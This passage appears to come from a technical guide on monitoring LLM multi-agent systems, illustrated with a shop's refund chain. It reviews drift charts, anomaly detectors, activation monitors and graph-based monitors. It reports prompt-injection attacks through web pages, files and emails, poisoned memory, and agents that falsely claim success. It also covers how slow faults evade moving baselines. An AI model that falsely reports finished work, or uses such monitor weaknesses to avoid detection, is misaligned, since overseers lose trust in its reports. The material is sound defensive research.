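2. Give the chain a frozen copy of the order database, a dummy refund service and empty memories, so that only the chain itself can change.
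3. Run the whole set twice on the first day to see how often the results differ by chance.
4. Repeat it every day, and record the outcomes along with the counts used for live traffic.

| Replayed requests | Live traffic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model, a prompt, a tool or a schema |
| Unchanged | Changed | The customers, or the agents' memories |
| Changed | Unchanged | A change that current customers rarely trigger |

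The shop can separate the two explanations in the middle row by running a second replay with a copy of the agents' current memories. For the first row, it can check its recent changes and rerun the set with the previous prompt. *AI Assurance* advises testing a new model and a new prompt separately before combining them, because otherwise nobody can tell which one caused a difference.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that replays its full test suite every day to notice drift within 24 hours. If a test that used to pass fails, the system drafts a corrected prompt, which a person reviews before it goes live.

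The simplest measure is the share of test requests whose outcome changed between two versions, such as from "refund" to "refuse". *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes this measure and warns that it misses changes within an outcome. If the refund is 3 EUR instead of 39 EUR, the outcome is still "refund", so the shop also has to check that the results are correct.

The two runs on the first day show how much change to expect from chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. If 12 of the shop's 200 outcomes change overnight but two runs on the same day differ in 10, the 12 changes are not good evidence of drift.

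### How often hosted models change

Replays also show how stable hosted models are. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They requested one token of output and the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens (log probabilities). These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring windows of 24 responses and flagged only large, unusual jumps.

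They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which one might expect to stay the same. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted did not answer, and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. It also can't show whether a change came from a new model or new hardware, or whether the answers got worse. For the refund chain, it would work best as a trigger for running the full set of test requests early.

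Two studies from 2026 report that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). The provider could reassign that name to newer versions of the model.

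The other case involves a dated version of GPT-4o, which users would expect not to change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly the model, acting as an evaluator, influenced the preferences of self-adapting agents. The average effect was 1.18 over eight runs in May and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that the provider silently updated the model, but a fault in the test software, such as a parser that no longer read the evaluator's output, could also produce exactly zero in every run. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same dated version between June and December 2025.

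### When to reset the baseline

A new model, prompt or schema can make the old baseline meaningless. If the shop raises the limit for the refund reason from 200 to 400 characters, an increase in message length is no longer a sign of drift. When a provider releases a new model version, *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires operators to suspend the agent, discard its baseline, test the agent again and build a new baseline before the agent returns. This seems reasonable for an agent that pays out money, but excessive for one that only greets customers.

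The shop can avoid most of the interruption by testing the new version before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update if it fails tests of high-risk functions, such as billing and outputs that must have an exact format. *RADE* recommends testing each update with a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed set, which also guards against prompts tuned to the familiar tests. Any learned detectors will need retraining at the same time.

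After an update or a repair, the shop can start the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

A moving baseline, such as the last 30 days, avoids resets, but agents can behave steadily while giving wrong answers. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested a moving baseline in a simulation. Five agents with memories asked each other 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning the new answers. Agents that never replaced their old memories settled into perfectly steady behaviour, but their accuracy on the changing questions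 fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

A moving baseline covering the last 200 steps removed most of the false alarms but let a slow fault through. The chart clearly detected one agent switching to a planted reply over 10 steps, but when the switch took 800 steps, the limits moved with the fault and the chart stayed mostly within them. Helm and colleagues show that a lasting shift can no longer be detected once the window contains only steps after it, and that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. They suspect that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack, but have not proved this.

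In the refund chain, a 30-day baseline would have risen to 2.4% after a month, hiding the increase. Repeated resets can have the same effect. Four resets that each add 0.4 points would raise the baseline failure rate from 2% to 3.6% without anyone deciding that 3.6% was acceptable. The shop should compare each new baseline with the first one and set a ceiling, perhaps 3%, that a reset can't change.

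## Detecting unusual runs by comparison with past ones

A control chart can show that the refund agent's failure rate has risen, but not which of today's refunds went wrong. To find those, a monitor can learn what a refund usually looks like from a set of past normal runs, then score each new run by its distance from them. This suits most operators because they have thousands of ordinary runs but only a handful of labelled failures.

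### Distance from a normal refund

Suppose the shop records three figures for every refund and computes each figure's average and standard deviation over past good runs. The numbers in brackets in the last two columns show how many standard deviations the new run is from the average.

| Figure | Past good runs | Repeated requests for evidence | Payment for A1072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 7 ± 1 | 10 (+3) | 7 (0) |
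| Duration in seconds | 9 ± 2 | 17 (+4) | 8 (−0.5) |
| Tokens written | 900 ± 150 | 1,650 (+5) | 930 (+0.2) |
| **Distance** | about 1 | **4.1** | **0.3** |

In the first new run, the order agent leaves out the evidence and the refund agent has to ask for it several times. The distance is the square root of the average squared deviation, so here it is √((3² + 4² + 5²)/3), or about 4.1. The second run used the wrong order number and paid the wrong customer, but its distance is only 0.3, so it looks more normal than most refunds that went well.

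The shop can set the threshold without examples of failed runs. It scores a few hundred good runs that it left out of the averages, and sets the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. The false-alarm rate will then be about 10% as long as good runs keep looking the same. The shop still needs known failures to measure recall, the share of failed runs that it flags.

Long runs also use more tokens, so this simple distance counts the same oddity twice. It also misses odd combinations, such as a fairly long run with fairly little text, if each figure is within its usual range. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, corrects for such correlations. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns, including the order of events.

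### How LumiMAS scores a run

LumiMAS, the monitor built by Solomon and colleagues, uses autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. If it has been trained only on normal runs, it rebuilds normal runs well and unusual ones badly. LumiMAS uses the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, as the run's distance from past normal runs.

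For the refund chain, the process would be:

1. The program logs a fixed set of events: the start and end of the whole run and of each agent's work, every model call, every use of a tool, and every error.
2. For each agent, it computes 35 execution features. They include the duration, the longest pause, the number of tokens, the share of tool calls that succeeded, the length of the output and the number of repeated actions.
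3. It also turns each text that a model wrote into an embedding of 384 numbers.
4. One autoencoder processes the execution features agent by agent, and another processes the embeddings text by text. Both use LSTM layers, a kind of network that goes through a sequence in order and carries a summary forward.
5. A third autoencoder takes the compressed lists from the first two, joins them and tries to rebuild the joined list.
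6. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

The error is the mean squared difference between the original deviations and the rebuilt ones. For example, an autoencoder trained only on ordinary refunds might rebuild the deviations (3, 4, 5) from the table as (1, 1, 1). The error would be (2² + 3² + 4²)/3, or 9.7. The autoencoder might rebuild the small deviations of the A1072 payment almost perfectly.

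Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, which took under five minutes on a graphics processor. But they used known failures to set the threshold, choosing the value that worked best on 200 labelled runs, half of them failures. A team that copied the method exactly would need about a hundred known failures before it could start.

### Results by type of failure

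Solomon and colleagues tested the monitor on several kinds of failure. Two of their applications were designed to provoke hallucinations (made-up answers) and biased answers. In the others, they attacked the agents by planting malicious text in the user's request, on a web page or in the database the agents consulted. The table gives results for the third, combined autoencoder and for GPT-4o, a language model that judged each agent's input and output. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

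| Failure | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | F1 of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page | 94.2% | 6.0% | 0.941 | 0.681 |
| Malicious request (average of three attacks) | 84.2% | 23.8% | 0.803 | 0.750 |
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 0.733 | 0.332 |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 0.661 | 0.909 |
| Poisoned memory | 60.8% | 65.4% | 0.536 | 0.814 |

Half of the test runs were bad, so a monitor that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.667. The combined autoencoder scored slightly lower on bias and much lower on poisoned memory, where it flagged good runs more often than bad ones.

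The pattern makes sense because the malicious web page led an agent to follow one link after another, which made the run longer and more repetitive, while the poisoned database gave the agent a false fact and the agent then worked as usual. The autoencoder that used only text did better on poisoned memory, with an F1 of 0.714. A variant that joined the features and embeddings before compressing them reached 0.745, but its score on hallucinations fell to 0.678. No version was best for every kind of failure, and an operator can't know which kind will come next.

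Across all seven scenarios, counting the three request attacks separately, the combined version's false-alarm rate averaged 26.7%. Its clearest advantage was speed. It averaged 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that used a language model, and it used no tokens. The shop could score every refund before the chatbot finished writing its answer.

Performance also varied a lot between applications. When the attackers put misinformation into the request, the monitor flagged 1% of good runs in a program that wrote stories and 38% in one that planned trips. When the agents used o3-mini instead, the F1 score for detecting hallucinations fell from 0.733 to 0.599, possibly because o3-mini wrote less text for the monitor to use.

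Natural failures may be harder to detect than planted ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested monitors trained only on good runs. The monitors caught more than half of the planted loops in most datasets. The study then collected 30 runs with no planted faults, 11 of which failed. The monitors' AUROC on these runs was 0.31 to 0.42, so they tended to score failed runs as more normal than successful ones.

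Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Seven of the 11 failed runs had stopped early, and a few lines of code caught all seven, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call.

### What an accuracy of 98% depends on

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, report much better results. They recorded runs of two applications, a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research and writing assistant with nine. They labelled 4,275 runs of the first and 894 of the second as normal or anomalous. (The class counts for the first add up to 4,725, which also fits the reported test results better, so 4,275 is probably a misprint.)

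The study extracted 16 features from each trace, such as the number of steps, the time taken and the tokens used. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was trained on labelled normal and abnormal runs and reached 98% accuracy on the first application and 95% on the second. Support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a tight boundary around the normal runs, reached 96% and 90%.

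These figures look better than they would in production, partly because 62% to 64% of the runs were anomalous. A monitor that flagged every run would be more than 60% accurate. The false-alarm rates, which can be calculated from the reported errors, are more informative. SVDD flagged about 9 of 272 normal test runs (3%) for the stock-market assistant, but 12 of 49 (24%) for the research assistant.

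The labels matter even more. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it contained an error, left the path an expert had set for it, or called any agent or tool more than once. A program can check the last rule exactly by counting calls in the trace. The numbers of steps and tool calls were also among the features that influenced the detectors most, so the detectors partly relearned the rule used to label the runs. In the refund chain, this rule would flag even a harmless second database query after a timeout.

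Most of the bad runs were easy to detect because they contained loops or errors, which made them long. The runs the detectors missed were short and had left the expected path without looping or raising an error. XGBoost missed 13 bad runs of the stock-market assistant, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Adding a second detector of this kind would have helped little, because both relied on the same features.

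### Comparing what happens inside the model

Some failures that can't be detected from the length or wording of a run may still be detectable from the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally to produce its output. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The final state of the database determines whether a run succeeded, so falsely telling a customer that a refund is on its way doesn't count as a success.

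The monitor reads the activations in the model's last layer just before each step. For the main agent, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, that gives 4,096 numbers. The reference consists of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the steps of successful runs. The distance of step *t* is

```
z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d
```

where h_t is the list of activations at that step and d is its length. This is the same calculation as in the refund table, with 4,096 figures instead of three. The score of the whole run is that of its most unusual step.

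In 660 runs, 64 of which succeeded, the methods separated failed runs from successful ones as follows:

| What the monitor compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Embedding of the agent's text | 0.551 |

Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the reference when scoring it, which avoids inflating the results. The activations did best, but simply counting steps came fairly close. Part of the activations' lead came from length, since their AUROC fell to 0.679 once the researchers removed its effect.

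The result is much weaker for failures with no surface sign. Among runs without tool errors (73 failures and 62 successes from a partly different set), activations had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The payment for A1072 belongs in this group.

It may be harder still, because in most of the failed runs the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif also tested arithmetic problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, which is more like a wrong order number. On one set of school problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models, and for one of them the text embedding did slightly better than the activations.

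#### Why the text scores changed with the customer

The text embedding had done well in an earlier set of runs where GPT-4o played the customer, with an AUROC of 0.805 compared with 0.781 for activations. When a local open model played the customer instead, with the agent's settings unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.547 for text and rose to 0.810 for activations.

The monitor embedded only the agent's side of the conversation, but the agent's replies depend on how the customer words things, in good runs and bad ones alike. A different customer can therefore make good and bad runs harder to tell apart, even if the agent fails just as often. This explanation is plausible, but Naagarajan and Streif showed only that the scores depend on the simulated customer and did not test why. The two sets contained just 21 and 13 successful runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a shop shouldn't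 rely on a text monitor that it has tested only with simulated customers.

Operators can read activations only from models they run on their own machines. The large hosted models return text, so operators who use them can compare runs only by text, tool errors and execution features.

#### One bad step in a long run

A monitor that averages over all steps can miss a single bad one. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, averaged the embeddings of an agent's planned steps and applied three standard detectors, none of which reached an F1 above 0.69. Naagarajan and Streif avoided this problem by scoring each run by its most unusual step, but this method was best or tied for best on only 3 of their 13 datasets. On several arithmetic datasets, averaging the three highest step scores worked better, probably because a wrong answer makes several steps slightly unusual. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026),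 in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, score single steps similarly, but only to locate errors in runs that have already failed.

Advani's own detector also compares the plan with the task. This matters because a plan can be valid but wrong for the task, such as a normal refund for a customer who only asked the price of a lamp. A network that learned only to rebuild valid plans reached an F1 of 0.75. When it also learned which plan belonged to which task, the F1 rose to 0.92. GPT-5 made the bad plans for this test by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones, and these may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

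### Keeping the reference valid

The reference doesn't have to be large. In a smaller set of runs with 21 successes, the AUROC for activations was 0.842 with all 21 in the reference and above 0.80 with only three. An autoencoder has far more to learn, but a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day could collect 2,000 training runs, the number LumiMAS used, in two days.

A company that compares new refund runs with past ones would have to decide which past runs were good. It could take those where the payment matched the order and no complaint came within a month, but these would still include some failures. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference, the AUROC for activations didn't fall, but the AUROC for text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They attribute the stable result for activations to that reference covering single steps, most of which are normal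 even in a failed run. In their explanation, the text reference does worse because it covers whole runs, so every failed run adds its unusual wording.

Changes to the chain harm the monitor more than a few bad examples do. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner's agents a new tool for checking the weather, the share of good runs that LumiMAS flagged rose from 25% to 89%. When they only reworded an agent's description, the share rose from 25% to 27%. The shop should therefore retrain the monitor when it adds a tool, but could probably skip retraining after a small edit to a prompt, provided it checks the false-alarm rate.

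A new model also requires new reference runs. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor that had learned from one model's runs had an AUROC of 0.527 on a second model's runs and flagged 75% of the good ones. Recalibrating it on the second model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

Sometimes a detector still ranks runs fairly well in a new setting, but its alarm threshold no longer works. The same study applied its method to 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected, and the method achieved a respectable AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would. AUROC also reflects performance at thresholds no operator would use, such as those that flag half of all good runs. Operators should therefore ask for recall at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

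That study also compared a simple distance with a network that tracks the sequence of steps. The network caught 40 percentage points more of the failures when a run continued for nine or more steps after the fault, but only 9 points more when three or fewer steps remained. The refund chain has only eight hops, so a simple distance may work nearly as well for it.

### When one run in a hundred is bad

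The table applies LumiMAS's results for hallucinations, a recall of 64.6% and a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, to 10,000 runs with different shares of failures:

| Share of bad runs | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,230 | 580 | 85% |
| 17.5% | 1,131 | 957 | 54% |
| 5% | 323 | 1,102 | 23% |
| 1% | 65 | 1,148 | **5%** |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,159 | 0.6% |

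The first row matches the test set, and its 85% is the precision that Solomon and colleagues report. The second row uses the failure rate from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which reports 1,730 failures in 9,876 runs of eight model families on τ-bench's successor. Those tasks are meant to be difficult. If the refund chain fails on only 1% of requests, staff would get about 1,200 alerts per 10,000 refunds, and about 1,150 of them would concern customers who had received the right refund.

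Better recall would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad runs, only 8% of its alerts would be right. At the present recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11.6% to about 0.65% for half of the alerts to be right.

Most of the other detectors' alarms would also be false when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their best combination of signals, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. At a failure rate of 1%, the same calculation gives SVDD a precision of about 23% on the stock-market assistant, where its accuracy was 96%, and 4% on the research assistant, where its accuracy was 90%.

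Solomon and colleagues reduce false alarms by passing each flagged run to a language model, which can reclassify it as harmless. This lowered the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. If the reduction were the same for hallucinations and the model dismissed no real failures, precision at 1% would rise from 5% to 12%.

### Using the scores to choose which runs to review

These figures rule out stopping a payment on every alert, since that would delay more than one good customer in ten. The scores are still useful for deciding which runs people should review first. If 1% of refunds are bad, a reviewer who reads 100 random runs will find one bad one on average, compared with about five in 100 flagged runs. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend ranking runs for human review.

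The shop can also use the scores to choose which traces to keep. In the 1% row of the table, the monitor flags about 12% of all runs, including 65 of the 100 bad ones. If the shop instead stored the full text of a random 12% of runs, it would keep only about 12 of the bad ones.

Reviewing runs gradually gives the shop the labelled failures it lacked at the start, and a detector trained on them can do better. Advani trained one to find false successes, where the agent tells the customer it has done something it hasn't. The detector used little more than counts of words and word pairs. When it flagged the highest-scoring 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alerts were right. The best language-model judge found 13% when flagging the same share of runs.

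About 7% of the runs in that comparison were false successes. If only 1% were, the detector's precision would be about 12%, still more than twice that of LumiMAS for hallucinations. The detector transferred poorly between an airline and a shop, with its AUROC falling to 0.70 or less. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought a simple version's AUROC back up to between 0.79 and 0.83.

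The shop should use an exact rule first wherever it can write one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared both approaches on the same runs, in which agents had to collect figures with tools and add them up. The distance-based monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of 63 good runs. A program that recomputed the total from the tool results caught 60% and flagged no good runs. Together with a check that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96%. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of the failures and again raised no false alarms in 64 good runs. Even with no false alarms in 127 good runs, the true rate could be about 2%, so a shop with thousands of refunds should still expect some.

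For refunds, the equivalent rules would check the order number against the customer's message and the amount against the order. The distance score would then rank the runs that pass, to help catch failures that no rule covers. The reviewers should also read a small random sample of low-scoring runs. A failure like the payment for A1072 would never reach the top of the list, so without this sample the shop could not estimate how many similar failures the monitor had missed.

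## Watching which agents talk to which

If the order agent calls the refund service directly, its message can be valid JSON, on topic and faithful to the customer's request. The call is still a fault, because only the refund agent should decide on payments. An operator can detect this by checking the sender and recipient of each message.

### From a trace to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. To build one from a trace, a program makes each agent, tool and structured system a node. The first time one node sends a message to another, the program draws an edge from the sender to the receiver. Each later message from the same sender to the same receiver adds one to that edge's count. The program also records the time of every message.

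The program should take the sender and receiver from the message records, because the span tree does not always show which agents talk to each other. For example, the refund agent's span sits beneath the order agent's, but the refund agent reports its result to the chatbot.

In a normal refund, the eight hops become eight edges between six nodes: the chatbot, the three agents behind it, the database and the refund service. Each edge carries one message.

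Six nodes allow 30 directed edges, so 22 of them should stay empty. The shop would probably permit one of those 22, from the refund agent back to the order agent, so that the refund agent can request missing evidence.

| Anomaly | Example | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between agents that shouldn't communicate | The chatbot passes the customer's text straight to the refund agent | An edge outside the expected graph |
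| A request to the wrong agent | The planner asks the refund agent to look up the order | An unexpected edge, and none to the database |
| A loop | The refund agent keeps asking for evidence and the order agent keeps answering | Two edges with a count of six instead of one or none |
| A sudden rise in traffic | The refund service gets 2,000 calls in a day with 1,000 requests | One edge far busier than those before it |
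| An unusual path of normal steps | The order agent writes its evidence without querying the database | Only permitted edges, but two are missing |

A topic check might also catch the request to the wrong agent. In the other cases, every message could pass one.

### Rules for edges, rounds and paths

The shop can write the expected graph down as a short list of rules:

```
allowed receivers
  chatbot:       planner
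  planner:       order_agent
  order_agent:   database, refund_agent
  refund_agent:  refund_service, order_agent, chatbot

limits for one request
  refund_agent -> order_agent:         2 messages
  accepted refunds for one order:      1
  all messages:                        20

required first
  before refund_service:  a database record with the same order_id
```

Ordinary code can check all of this without training data. Where possible, the shop should enforce the first group as permissions, for example by giving only the refund agent a password for the refund service. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly declare which agents may use a tool but don't enforce it.

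The shop needs to compare traffic between edges, because a sale can double every count without anything being wrong. It can divide the number of calls to the refund service by the number of messages from the chatbot to the planner, and plot that ratio on a control chart.

The last rule catches a payment without a lookup, but not an order agent that queries the database and then ignores the record. *GRADE* (2026) distinguishes execution edges, which show what ran after what, from dependency edges, which show what relied on what. An order agent that ignored the record would have an execution edge but no dependency edge. A program can infer the dependency when the price and delivery date from the record reappear in the evidence. The payment for A1072 passes even this test, because the order agent did rely on the record it received.

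### How SentinelAgent checks nodes, edges and paths

SentinelAgent combines rules like these with language models. It works as follows:

1. Before the system starts, the monitor reads the descriptions of all agents and tools and draws a graph of the permitted connections. A language model drafts lists of normal and risky behaviour, which security experts correct.
2. During a run, the monitor turns the incoming trace into a second graph of what actually happens.
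3. It checks each node. An agent should keep to its role and its permitted tools, and a tool's output should fit the tool's description.
4. It checks each edge for messages that carry hidden instructions or change a task without authority.
5. It compares the path so far with a library of risky paths. If one matches, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter threshold. If those find nothing, a person decides.

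The library lists risky paths rather than normal ones because He and colleagues expected too many false alarms if they treated every unpredicted path as a possible attack.

They tried the monitor on two systems. The first was an email assistant with agents that sort, summarise and answer messages. In two test attacks, an incoming email manipulated the assistant into forwarding a message or revealing the user's calendar. Both attacks followed the same path between agents as an ordinary email that needs an automatic reply, so the monitor had to rely on the content of the messages and the arguments of the tool calls to tell them apart from normal traffic.

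The path was more useful in the second system, Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One. Text in a file led its agents to run code that sent data to an outside server. Reading a file and running code are both normal for the system, but the sequence matched a stored risky path.

These case studies show that the design can detect and explain a few attacks that its designers had in mind. The studies use test traces that He and colleagues made themselves. The paper reports neither recall nor a false-alarm rate, so an operator can't tell how often the monitor would interrupt normal runs, or whether it would notice an ordinary mistake.

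### Finding loops when the wording changes

A limit on rounds will eventually stop any loop, but it can also stop useful work. If a customer returns five lamps from five orders, the order agent has to query the database five times. A monitor therefore has to check whether the repetition is making progress.

Exact repeats are easy to detect. If the order agent requests A1027 three times and gets the same record each time, the three calls have identical names, arguments and results. Two language models in a loop rarely repeat themselves word for word. The refund agent may write "Please send the evidence", then "I still need the report of damage", then "Can you confirm how the lamp arrived?" Comparing the texts would show no exact repeat, although the refund agent has learned nothing new.

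George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested several ways to find unproductive loops without labelled training data. They recorded 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant with a supervisor and two other agents. Only 57 runs contained such a loop. The methods were:

- **Edge counts.** Flag the run if one edge's count is far above the average for that run.
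- **Repeated sequences.** List all calls in order of time, and flag the run if some sequence of three or more calls recurs unusually often.
- **Text similarity.** Embed the outputs of spans that share a parent, and flag the run if two are nearly the same.
- **Sequences, then text.** Look for a repeated sequence first, and flag the run only if the texts are also similar.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
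|---|---|---|---|
| Edge counts | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Text similarity | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Sequences, then text | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Edge counts did badly because normal runs also use some edges often. The formula also compares each edge's count with the average for the same run, so it would miss a loop that passes through the whole chain five times, because every count would be five. A fixed limit would catch that loop.

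Text similarity found 52 of the 57 loops but also flagged 267 good runs. Many of these good runs contained price histories of two different companies, which had similar embeddings even though the numbers differed. A shop would have the same problem with the records of two orders for the same lamp.

The combined method found about 49 loops and flagged about 30 of the 1,518 other runs, or 2%. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so results on new runs would probably be worse. The method can't find a loop in which the agents call different tools each time, because it compares texts only after it has found a repeated sequence.

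For refunds, the shop could test progress more directly. After each round between the order agent and the refund agent, a program would compare the new evidence with the old, field by field. If the item, the delivery date and the other fixed fields are unchanged and no missing field has been filled in, the round made no progress, however the agents worded their messages. Free-text fields, such as the report of damage, would still need a judge.

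### Detectors that compare an agent with its neighbours

A learned graph detector estimates which agent doesn't fit in with the agents connected to it. It embeds each agent's message, then compares the embedding with those of the connected agents' messages.

In a simplified example with invented two-number embeddings, four agents debate a question and all read each other's answers. Three of them have the embedding (4, 0) and the fourth has (0, 4). The fourth agent's neighbours average (4, 0), which is 5.7 away from its own embedding. For each of the others, the neighbours average (2.7, 1.3), which is 1.9 away. The fourth agent therefore gets the highest score.

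In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, so disagreement is informative. The agents in a refund chain do different jobs, so the order agent's evidence should look nothing like the chatbot's greeting. A detector for such a chain has to learn which differences are normal, and it does so with a graph neural network. The network repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights learned from past runs.

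#### GUARDIAN, which follows a debate over time

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) applies this idea to multi-round debates. Each agent gets a new node in every round, and edges run from the answers in one round to the agents that read them in the next. A two-layer graph network gives each node information from two steps away, and another network combines the rounds.

The detector then rebuilds the embeddings and the pattern of edges, much as LumiMAS rebuilds a run's features, and removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error before the next round. A further term in the training objective trains the network to discard redundant detail.

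In the main tests, four agents answered questions from standard test sets while they either made their own mistakes or were under attack. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and no attack, the agents solved 34.6% of a set of mathematics problems in an ordinary debate and 56.2% with GUARDIAN. GUARDIAN's detection rate averaged above 80% across the tests. Between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed were not faulty, depending on the questions and the type of fault.

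Zhou, Wang and Yang found that these wrongful removals did little harm, because the remaining agents could still answer. A refund chain has no spare refund agent, so if the monitor removes the one it has, the customer gets no refund.

The shape of the network affected the results. On the same problems, accuracy was 52.2% when each agent read the answers of only a quarter of the others, and 57.3% when it read three quarters. The number of agents mattered more:

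| Agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | 55.1% | 56.2% | 51.2% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 50.2% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 28.3% | 34.6% | 38.1% | 34.5% | 37.2% |

The full version lost more than ten points as the number of agents rose from four to seven, although the paper describes this performance as consistent. With six or seven agents, using the history made the results worse. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

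#### Comparing the detectors

Other graph detectors learn from labelled attacks. *G-Safeguard* (2025) flags suspicious agents and intervenes in the links between them. It reports that this lowered the success rate of several types of attack by between 12.67% and 22.01%.

In April 2026, Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián published GAMMAF, an open-source framework for testing such detectors under the same conditions. It generates synthetic data from systems of agents and runs different detectors on them. ScienceToStartup's *GAMMAF* describes a graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges are communication channels, with a processed form of the text in place of the raw messages. According to PulseAugur's *Researchers launch Gammaf, an open-source framework for benchmarking LLM multi-agent system security*, effective responses to attacks also reduced operating costs. GUARDIAN had a similar side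 effect, because each removal left fewer agents to call. But GAMMAF tests security, and a detector that recognises hostile messages may still miss a non-malicious agent's mistake.

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, tested 25 detectors on ordinary mistakes. Their agents solved escape-room puzzles made of small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong. About 20% of the 17,180 actions were wrong. Some of the results were:

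| Detector | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TAM, a graph method | Good actions only | 0.42 |
| DOMINANT, a graph method | Good actions only | 0.70 |
| G-Safeguard | A small share of labelled errors | 0.80 |
| G-Safeguard | Full labels | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, without a graph | Full labels | 0.88 |

Among the detectors trained only on good actions, one graph method did best, but another did worse than guessing. With full labels, XGBoost, which used features such as token counts and embeddings, beat the graph method G-Safeguard, possibly because the agents followed a largely fixed sequence of actions and the graph added little information.

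The detectors were weakest at finding errors in the choice of the next puzzle, with an average AUROC of 0.51. That error resembles a planner choosing the wrong agent. In a chain with a fixed graph, checking against the list of permitted edges would catch a wrong choice without a trained detector.

Graph detectors may also partly measure the size of a run, since longer runs have more edges and failed runs are often longer. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about dependencies between steps helped to detect failed runs after accounting for size. In 376 runs of programming tasks, it raised the AUROC by 0.147 when the effect of size was modelled as a straight line, but the gain disappeared (−0.005) when the model allowed a curve. In 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, a gain of about 0.045 remained with either model. An operator should therefore compare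 any graph detector with a simple count of steps before adopting it.

### When agents choose their own partners

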